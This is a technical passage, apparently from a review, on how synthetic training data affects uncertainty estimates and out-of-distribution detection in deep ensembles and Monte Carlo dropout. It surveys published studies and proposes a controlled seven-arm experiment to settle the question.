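At 371 million images, the network trained on the mixture had the same accuracy as the one trained on real data alone (66%) but a slightly lower FPR95, so accuracy can't explain the improvement. The network trained only on generated images had the lowest FPR95 of all, even though its accuracy was 55%.

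The same results can be used to estimate roughly what happens when generated images are added to real ones instead of replacing them. Singh and colleagues drew their mixtures at random. If the draws took about equal numbers of real and generated images, the mixture of 128 million contained about 64 million of each. On that assumption, adding 64 million generated images to 64 million real ones lowered FPR95 from 92% to 81%, while adding 64 million more real images lowered it to 84%. Starting from 128 million real images, adding another 128 million lowered FPR95 from 84% to 82% if they were generated and to 81% if they were real. Generated images therefore improved detection about as much as real ones in this comparison.

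There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. All of these detectors accepted at least three-quarters of the SUN images as familiar. The comparison also depends on the measure. On SUN, the CLIP trained only on generated images had almost the same FPR95 as a separately trained CLIP that used 400 million real images (75% and 74%), but a much lower AUROC (0.73 against 0.82). The separately trained CLIP's FPR95 was also eight points lower than that of the CLIP trained on the 371 million real images in the table. This is twice the improvement from mixing, so differences between two real-data recipes can be larger than the effect of generated data.

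"Unfamiliar" also has a looser meaning for CLIP. Its training images come from across the web or were generated from very broad prompts, and surely include scenes like those in SUN. A SUN image counts as OOD here only because it fits none of the ImageNet class names. The problem is different for a hospital's ensemble trained on a few thousand scans, which may receive inputs unlike any in its training data.

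### Mutual information and predictive entropy can disagree

For an ensemble, the result may depend on which uncertainty score the user ranks inputs by. Mutual information is high only when members disagree, while predictive entropy is also high when they agree but are each unsure. Four hypothetical inputs to a two-member ensemble show where each score fails.

| Input | Members' probabilities | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
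|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, ambiguous | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 |
| Familiar, rare | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.8, 0.2) | 0.336 | 0.058 |
| OOD, members disagree | (0.95, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.631 | 0.195 |
| OOD, members share the same doubt | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.673 | 0 |

Predictive entropy ranks the ambiguous familiar input above both OOD inputs, so a detector using it would flag a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7 before it flagged a letter of the alphabet. Mutual information does not have this problem, but it fails to detect the OOD input on which the members all make the same uncertain prediction, ranking it below a rare familiar input.

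Generated samples can affect predictive entropy and mutual information differently. In the earlier example of random label errors, familiar inputs had a predictive entropy of 0.423 nats and zero mutual information. An OOD input with a predictive entropy of 0.4 nats would then rank as more familiar than those inputs by entropy, but mutual information could still distinguish it if the members disagreed about it.

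Shared generated samples may instead make the members agree on an OOD input while each remains unsure. If the members that predicted (0.95, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.6) both move to their average, (0.675, 0.325), predictive entropy stays at 0.631 nats and mutual information falls from 0.195 to zero. Predictive entropy is the safer score in this case, but samples that teach confident labels, as in the fox example, lower both scores. A user who adds generated data should therefore compare OOD detection with both scores before and after adding it. If detection gets worse only with mutual information, the members probably disagree less than before. If it gets worse only with predictive entropy, noisy or soft labels are the more likely cause.

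### When false alarms must be rare

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. If a system handles 10,000 familiar inputs a day, the threshold used for FPR95 produces 500 false alarms. Many users would tolerate at most 100, a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at low false-alarm rates. Suppose every OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than 99% of familiar inputs, but a lower score than the remaining 1%. The AUROC is then 0.99, but a threshold with a false-alarm rate below 1% detects no OOD inputs.

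In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) measured detection at false-alarm rates up to 1%. They call a false alarm a false positive, but in FPR95 a false positive is an OOD input that the detector wrongly accepts. Their score rescales the area under this part of the detection curve so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.75 means the detector catches about 50% of OOD inputs on average over these false-alarm rates, and 0.53 means it catches about 6%.

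They combined both methods in a *dropout ensemble* of five networks, each run ten times with dropout on, and ranked inputs by the mutual information of the 50 predictions. They compared this with a deep ensemble of five networks with dropout off, which is not an ordinary deep ensemble because they trained it partly on images altered to increase the loss. The last column of the table is for a new training method, described below.

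| Training data | OOD inputs | Deep ensemble | Dropout ensemble | Dropout ensemble, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | clothing | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | random noise | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | digits | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | random noise | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
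| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| SVHN | random noise | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope (objects) | – | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | random noise | – | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Everett and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail at low false-alarm rates, but their results for the dropout ensemble are mixed. It detected noise almost perfectly after training on CIFAR-10 or images of clothing, but missed nearly all of it after training on images of digits. The deep ensemble performed close to chance in six of its eight tests.

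The deep ensemble did poorly partly because it made only five predictions per input. When Everett and colleagues left dropout on in those same five networks, the score rose in every test, and for CIFAR-10 against noise it rose from 0.53 to 1.00. Five members can agree by chance. If each confidently picked one of two classes at random, all five would agree on one input in 16. Mutual information would be close to zero for those inputs, whatever the training data.

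In all ten tests, dropout ensembles that ranked inputs by mutual information also outperformed a detector based on the highest softmax probability. This fits an earlier result by Smith and Gal (2018), which Everett and colleagues cite, that mutual information detects OOD inputs far better than predictive entropy.

None of these experiments added generated samples, but such samples might make the most difference at low false-alarm rates. The familiar inputs with the highest scores tend to be rare or odd. If good generated samples lowered the scores of the top 1% of familiar inputs in the example with an AUROC of 0.99, AUROC would rise by only 0.01, to 1, while detection at a false-alarm rate below 1% would rise from 0 to 100%. Stray samples that cause a few OOD inputs to be missed would have the opposite effect. An evaluation based on AUROC alone could miss most of the benefit.

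### Training that raises disagreement away from the data

Generated samples of the known classes are meant to help ensemble members agree on inputs like the real data. Some researchers instead use artificial inputs to make members disagree on inputs unlike the real data.

Everett and colleagues' new training method creates artificial inputs close to the real ones. It shifts each training image slightly in the direction that most reduces mutual information, and then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

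$$\beta\left(\frac{\mathrm{MI}(x')-\mathrm{MI}(x)}{\log C}-\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_{\max}}\right)^2 .$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the shifted one, C the number of classes, ε the size of the shift and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if mutual information rises in proportion to the shift, up to its highest possible value at the largest shift. It therefore trains the network so that disagreement grows with distance from the training images, without any examples of OOD inputs.

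Detection at low false-alarm rates improved or was already perfect in nine of the ten tests. It got worse in the test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. Accuracy fell by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet, and stayed within 2% of the ordinary ensemble's on the other datasets.

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, reach much further from the data. They were worried about accidental agreement in small ensembles, which they call *uncertainty collapse*. Their method, MOD, applies to regression and minimises

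$$L_{\text{in}}-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{Var}_m(\mu_m(x))\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the training data. The second rewards variance among the members' predicted means $\mu_m(x)$, and γ sets the strength of that reward. Q is the uniform distribution over a bounded region that contains all possible inputs. At each training step, the method draws a batch of unlabeled inputs from Q and adjusts the members so that their predictions for those inputs differ more.

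Most of these random inputs lie far from the training data, so the members can disagree on them without fitting the real examples worse. Jain and colleagues recommend the largest γ that does not harm predictions on held-out data. As real data accumulate, this rule tends to give a smaller γ, so the members disagree less, as they should.

They chose the uniform distribution because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will turn up, and it is the safest choice in the worst case. If there are N possible inputs, no OOD distribution is further than log N from the uniform one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Any other choice of Q gives some input a probability below 1/N, and an OOD distribution concentrated on that input is further than log N from Q.

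Jain and colleagues tested MOD on 38 protein-DNA binding datasets, nine standard regression datasets and one image dataset. MOD improved both predictions and calibration on OOD examples without making predictions worse on familiar ones. Their goal was better predictions and uncertainty estimates, not only OOD detection, so their results don't directly show how well MOD would rank OOD inputs in classification. For images, uniformly random pixels also look like noise, and ensemble members that learn to disagree about noise may still agree about a photo of an unfamiliar object, such as a fox.

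Could a user add generated samples and apply MOD as well? The two would pull against each other wherever the samples stray outside the real data. Suppose the members are flexible enough to predict freely at each input and assume a fixed noise variance $s^2$. At an input x with label y, the ordinary loss averaged over members is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\Big[(\bar\mu(x)-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}_m(\mu_m(x))\Big].$$

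Training on labelled examples therefore penalises disagreement directly. If w(x) is the density of labelled examples, real and generated together, and q is the uniform density, the combined loss multiplies the variance at x by

$$\frac{w(x)}{2s^2}-\gamma q .$$

Where this is positive, training reduces disagreement. With s = 0.2 and γ = 1, it is positive wherever w(x) exceeds 8% of the uniform density, so even a low density of stray samples could cancel the effect of MOD around them. Giving generated samples less weight in the loss reduces their contribution to w(x) proportionally.

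One variant of MOD rewards disagreement most at random inputs far from their five nearest training examples. If generated samples count as training examples, a stray sample makes nearby inputs look well supported by data, and the reward shrinks where it is needed. A further change, measuring distance only to real examples, would avoid this.

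## Direct measurements so far, and an experiment that could decide

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that either added synthetic data or measured disagreement, but not both. A few small, recent studies did both. In the two most relevant to the question, the synthetic data came from physical models of the human body rather than from a generator fitted to real examples.

### Ensembles trained on simulated patients

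Kuhlmann, Martin and Pojtinger (2026), in *Use of synthetic data for training dose estimation neural networks*, tested deep ensembles that predict the radiation dose to a patient's chest during a CT scan. They had 116 real scans, 28 of which they kept for testing, and 200 artificial bodies from XCAT, a program that builds anatomy from settings such as height and organ volume. A physics simulation supplied the correct doses for both. For each of four mixtures of real and artificial data, they trained five networks from different random seeds and used the variance of the five predictions as their measure of epistemic uncertainty.

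The table gives the uncertainty of the dose summed over organs, for whichever test patient had the highest value. The last column gives the average deviation of a related total that weights organs by their sensitivity to radiation.

| Real share of training data | Epistemic (%) | Aleatoric (%) | Total (%) | Average deviation of weighted dose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 26.0 |
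| 10% | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

The ensemble trained without real scans had higher epistemic uncertainty than the real-only model and the other two ensembles, but it was still overconfident. The true average dose lay outside its uncertainty range but inside the ranges of the other three.

With 20% real data, epistemic uncertainty was a quarter lower than in the real-only ensemble, as critics of synthetic data would predict. But total uncertainty was higher (6.8% compared with 5.0%) because the aleatoric estimate was 75% higher. The same row of the table could therefore also support the view that synthetic data makes ensembles too uncertain.

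The published errors don't show whether the lower epistemic uncertainty was justified. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average deviations, and the errors for the 10% mixture and the real-only ensemble are identical for all 16 organs and tissues, which suggests a copying mistake. The amount of real data also differed between ensembles. If every mixture used all 200 artificial bodies, the 20% mixture contained about 50 real scans, while the real-only ensemble had up to 88. No ensemble was trained on all the available real scans plus artificial bodies, the usual form of augmentation.

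### Dropout on real and simulated mammograms

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Synthetic Medical Images*, Koukoutegos, Sizikova and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of Monte Carlo dropout predictions. They trained networks to outline breast lesions, using real mammograms from the INbreast collection and simulated ones from M-SYNTH, which models breast tissue and the X-rays passing through it. They then ran each test image through the network 20 times with dropout on.

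They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of the two areas. When they kept the patient data fixed and added more simulated images, the average standard deviation over dropout passes fell and then rose, staying between 0.08 and 0.22. When they removed patient data and added nothing, it rose slightly, staying between 0.19 and 0.25.

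Passes can have similar Dice scores without agreeing. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels, and one pass marks only its left half and another only its right half. They disagree about every pixel of the lesion, but both score 0.67, so the standard deviation of their scores is zero. It is also zero if all 20 passes miss the lesion. The score also can't be computed for a new mammogram, because the doctor has no true outline to compare the passes with.

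Calculating mutual information does not require a true outline. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) computed it on a similar task and reported averages of 0.002 for dropout and 0.013 for a deep ensemble. That study did not test the effect of synthetic training data.

Koukoutegos and colleagues report two other measures. One, which they call "data uncertainty", is the standard deviation of one network's Dice scores over the test images. It measures how uneven the network's performance is, so a network that scored 0.5 on every test image would have zero data uncertainty. As they added simulated images to a fixed set of patient images, data uncertainty rose on one test split, stayed about the same on another and fell on the third.

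The study defines "reader uncertainty" as variability between networks trained from different starting weights, which would be the disagreement within a small deep ensemble. But it reports a separate range for each of the three seeds, whereas disagreement between seeds would give one value for all three. With simulated data, the ranges for the first seed also exactly match those for the first test split. The reported reader uncertainty therefore appears to be the spread over test images within each seed, so the study does not measure ensemble disagreement.

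The samples are also small. INbreast has 105 mammograms with lesions, and a quarter of them, held out for testing, is about 26 images. If Dice scores were roughly Gaussian, a standard deviation of 0.20 estimated from 26 images would have a standard error of about 0.03. Some of the differences between test splits may therefore be due to chance.

### Uncertainty and error falling together

The simulators in those two studies were not fitted to the patients' data, so the studies can't show the effect of generator uncertainty. Alsafadi, Yaseen and Wu (2024) did use a fitted generator in *An Investigation on Machine Learning Predictive Accuracy Improvement and Uncertainty Reduction*. They started with 200 runs of a program that simulates a nuclear reactor's cooling. Each run has five physical settings as inputs and the share of steam at four heights as outputs. They fitted a variational autoencoder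 to the 200 runs, used it to generate 500 more, and trained networks on 200 to 700 examples in steps of 100.

Errors on 200 further simulator runs generally fell as Alsafadi and Wu added generated examples. They also trained Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over each weight, and the spread of those networks' predictions fell steadily too. This is what supporters of generated data expect. In earlier work, they found that the generated outputs agreed well with the simulator.

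The result doesn't show that uncertainty fell by the right amount. The usual training objective for such networks narrows the weight distributions as the number of examples grows, whether or not the examples are informative. Alsafadi and colleagues also retuned the networks' settings at each dataset size, so part of the change may come from the tuning.

Their other two measures don't answer the question. They used *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on held-out data to set the width of a prediction interval. The intervals narrowed mainly as the number of examples rose to 400. But they set the width using the same 200 test runs they used to measure accuracy, so the narrower intervals mostly reflect the fall in error.

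They also averaged the probability density that each Bayesian network gave to the true outputs. This average rose, but it rewards overconfidence. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the model reports a standard deviation of 1, its average density is 0.28. If it reports 0.1, the average rises to 0.40, even though typical errors are ten times the reported uncertainty. Log loss would penalize this overconfidence, rising from 1.4 to 48.6.

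Dropout uncertainty can fall without a consistent gain in accuracy. *Deep learning segmentation of non-perfusion area from color fundus images* describes networks that outline areas of the retina with poor blood supply. Giving them a GAN-generated angiogram alongside each colour photograph significantly lowered dropout uncertainty, but the Dice score improved for some images and worsened for others. The angiogram was an extra input, not an extra training example, so the result only suggests that synthetic training data might have the same effect.

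### Different generators, different effects

Two studies of single networks suggest that the kind of synthetic data matters more than the amount. In *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) compared two ways to make synthetic X-rays. An older method generates a whole new image from an altered medical report, while theirs edits a real X-ray to add or remove a finding and keeps the patient's anatomy. They retrained the final layer of seven networks on samples from 10,000 images of each kind. Training on the edited X-rays gave lower predictive entropy and better calibration than training on the fully generated ones.

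*Fill In The Gaps* (2024) used synthetic text to target the confidence ranges where a classifier was poorly calibrated. Adding 7% to 18% more data cut calibration error by 21% to 33%. Like the X-ray study, the paper did not measure disagreement.

Sun, Azizan and colleagues (2023) made the closest comparison of generators for ensembles in *Private Synthetic Data Meets Ensemble Learning*. They trained classifiers on synthetic tables from generators that add noise to protect privacy. An ensemble trained on resamples of one generated dataset was hardly better than a single classifier. With GANs, the best accuracy and calibration came from three generators, each fitted to its own random fifth of the real data. With two other types of generator, no ensemble helped.

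Varied generators may not fully explain the GAN result. Fitting a generator to a random fifth of the data itself protects privacy, so each generator could add less noise, which raised its "privacy budget" from 1 to 2.26. Sun and colleagues also replaced the real data entirely with synthetic data and used classifiers such as random forests, not neural networks.

None of these studies combined a learned generator, a deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, real data held fixed, and an OOD test.

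### Seven training sets

The missing experiment would train the same ensemble in seven ways:

| Arm | Training data for each member | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | n real samples | Baseline |
| Longer training | The same n, with as many weight updates as the larger sets get | Separates more data from more training |
| Transformations | n real samples and m cropped, shifted or flipped copies | Shows what variety does without a generator |
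| Shared generator | n real samples and the same m samples from one generator | Usual practice |
| Own generator | n real samples and m from a generator trained from new starting weights | Adds randomness in training the generator |
| Own resample | A bootstrap resample of the n, and m samples from a generator fitted to it | Adds variation due to limited real data |
| More real data | n + m real samples | Benchmark for a justified fall |

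Kua and Song's accuracy study is a useful template because it varied both the mixing ratio and the amount of real data. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, a larger dataset also means more weight updates, which may change the results on their own. The longer-training arm controls for this.

The transformations arm matters because ordinary transformations can change uncertainty by themselves. May, Caton and Dondio (2026), in *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, found that transformations improved calibration on skin images. In *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025), the dropout uncertainty maps of brain scans differed visibly after different transformations, and the maps did not reliably show where the errors were.

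The own-generator and own-resample arms are separate because restarting a generator does not capture the statistical uncertainty of its training data, but bootstrapping that data does (*Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, 2026).

Each arm also needs a control, because giving ensemble members different data can raise disagreement by itself. *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (2024) reports higher uncertainty on OOD data when each member is trained with different random augmentation. The control for the own-generator arm uses a single generator to draw fresh samples for each member, while the control for the own-resample arm trains members on bootstrap resamples of the real data with no generated samples.

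CIFAR-10 would be a practical place to start. Its 50,000 training images divide into five separate sets of 10,000. In each set, 5,000 images serve as the real data, and the other 5,000 are used only in the arm with more real data. This allows five repeats at a mixing ratio of 1, each with different real images. CIFAR-100 can supply near-OOD images, and photos of house numbers can serve as far-OOD images.

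Five repeats of the seven arms and two controls, with ten members each, require 450 classifiers. They also require 100 generators, if one of the ten generators in the own-generator arm is also used as the shared generator. Further runs should use a higher mixing ratio, a few hundred real images, and a generator pretrained on outside data.

Ten ensemble members are better than the usual five. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, states that the number of members affects the stability of the estimated variance. If the members' predictions are roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation estimated for one input has a relative error of about 35% with five members and 24% with ten.

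The same ten networks can test both methods if all of them train with dropout. They form a deep ensemble when dropout is switched off, and repeated passes through any one of them with dropout on give Monte Carlo dropout. Those passes can't show differences between generators, because each network trains on the output of only one generator.

A variant of the experiment could let the network learn its dropout rate. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), the learned rate fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4 as a simulated dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell with it. If generated samples count the same as real ones, adding them would probably lower the learned rate too, which could lead to the overconfidence that a fixed rate partly avoids.

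### What to measure

For every arm, the experiment should record:

- Mutual information and predictive entropy on familiar, near-OOD and far-OOD images.
- AUROC, with each of the two scores.
- FPR95 with a new threshold for each arm, and the share of OOD images accepted at the real-only arm's old threshold. The old threshold also needs a count of false alarms.
- Log loss, accuracy and average confidence on held-out real images.
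- The variation between the five repeats.

OOD detection and the response of epistemic uncertainty to added data need separate measurements because one can improve while the other gets worse. In Fellaji and colleagues' SVHN tests, label smoothing raised dropout's OOD detection score from 78.59% to 85.09%. But it also made mutual information respond less reliably to added data.

A single number can show how much of a fall in mutual information is unjustified. Write L for the log loss on held-out real images, and use "long", "gen" and "real" for the arms with longer training, a shared generator and more real data. Then

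$$\text{excess}=\big(\mathrm{MI}_{\text{long}}-\mathrm{MI}_{\text{gen}}\big)-\frac{L_{\text{long}}-L_{\text{gen}}}{L_{\text{long}}-L_{\text{real}}}\big(\mathrm{MI}_{\text{long}}-\mathrm{MI}_{\text{real}}\big).$$

The second term is the fall that the improvement in log loss would justify at the rate set by real data. With the earlier invented figures for this comparison, the excess is 0.05 − 0.015 = 0.035 nats.

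This benchmark fails if adding real data hardly changes the ensemble's uncertainty. In regression tests with 200 to 1,000 points, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) found that the variance from training randomness was almost unrelated to the training set size n, while the variance from data sampling fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. An ordinary ensemble mainly measures the variance from training randomness, so its mutual information might not fall even in the arm with more real data.

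The five repeats provide a second benchmark. If adding generated samples makes the members within each ensemble agree more, but makes the ensembles' averaged predictions vary more between repeats, the ensembles have become too certain. This comparison requires no assumption about how quickly mutual information should fall, but it misses any error that all five repeats share. Detecting such errors requires held-out labels.

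### What each view predicts

The table compares the shared-generator arm with the longer-training arm, except in the last row. Some entries apply the views to measurements that their supporters have not discussed.

| Measurement | Models become too certain | Estimates stay sound or improve | Ensembles become too uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log loss | Improves little or gets worse | Improves towards the level with more real data | Improves less than accuracy would suggest |
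| Confidence on familiar images | Above accuracy | Close to accuracy | Below accuracy |
| Mutual information, familiar | Falls more than log loss justifies | Falls in line with log loss | No clear prediction, but predictive entropy rises |
| Mutual information, near-OOD | Falls, for some images to the level of familiar ones | Falls less than on familiar images | No clear prediction, but predictive entropy rises |
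| Mutual information, far-OOD | Falls, but less than on near-OOD images | Changes little | No clear prediction, but predictive entropy rises |
| AUROC | Falls, mainly on near-OOD images | Stays the same or rises | Falls if entropy rises most on familiar images |
| FPR95, new threshold | Rises, mainly on near-OOD images | Stays the same or falls | Rises if entropy rises most on familiar images |
| OOD images accepted, old threshold | More | About the same | Fewer, with more false alarms |
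| Own generator or own resample instead of shared | Mutual information rises and log loss improves | Little changes | Under-confidence remains |

The prediction of excess uncertainty depends on labels being soft or randomly wrong. In a toy test by Wen and colleagues with five clusters of points, an ordinary ensemble was extremely confident everywhere except near the class boundaries, while Mixup, which softens labels, lowered an ensemble's confidence across the whole input space. We have little reason to expect the same drop in confidence if generated images have clean, definite labels. The experiment should therefore include a run with deliberately wrong labels and a manual check of a few hundred generated labels.

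Different views may be right for different types of image, since generated samples could improve predictions for common types and make the ensemble too certain about rare ones. The experiment should therefore report results by how many real examples of each type the ensemble was trained on. Five repeats are also too few to establish a small effect, because even if there were no effect, all five differences would have the same sign one time in 16.

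### What a practitioner can run today

Someone with an existing ensemble and a generator can already run the most useful part:

1. Set aside real data before fitting the generator. Use half to choose thresholds and half for the final measurements.
2. Train one ensemble on the remaining real data and another on the same data plus generated samples, with equal numbers of weight updates.
3. Compare log loss, confidence, accuracy and mutual information on the held-out data, both overall and for the groups that received the most generated samples.
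4. Collect inputs that the system ought to reject, such as scans of another body part, and compare detection at the old threshold and at a new one.

With five members per ensemble, this experiment requires training ten networks but no new method. The transformations arm requires another five networks. The comparison with more real data can be made by holding back half the training data and then restoring it.

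Giving each ensemble member its own generator is practical for tabular data, where generators take little compute to train. For large images, training the generators may take more compute than the rest of the experiment. Commercial image generators usually can't be refitted because their training data and code are private.

Testing whether a network can distinguish generated images from real ones is less informative, because almost any generator would fail, including useful ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that a network could very easily distinguish real images from those made by four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The paper also found that error on synthetic images roughly indicates error on real ones, but that a model chosen by its synthetic score alone can still perform poorly on real data.

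The quickest new result may need no further training. If Koukoutegos and colleagues kept the networks from their three seeds, they could run the same mammograms through all three and compute the mutual information for each pixel, then do the same with the 20 dropout passes. Three networks make a small ensemble, but the comparison would show whether ensemble disagreement and dropout disagreement rise or fall together as the share of simulated images grows.
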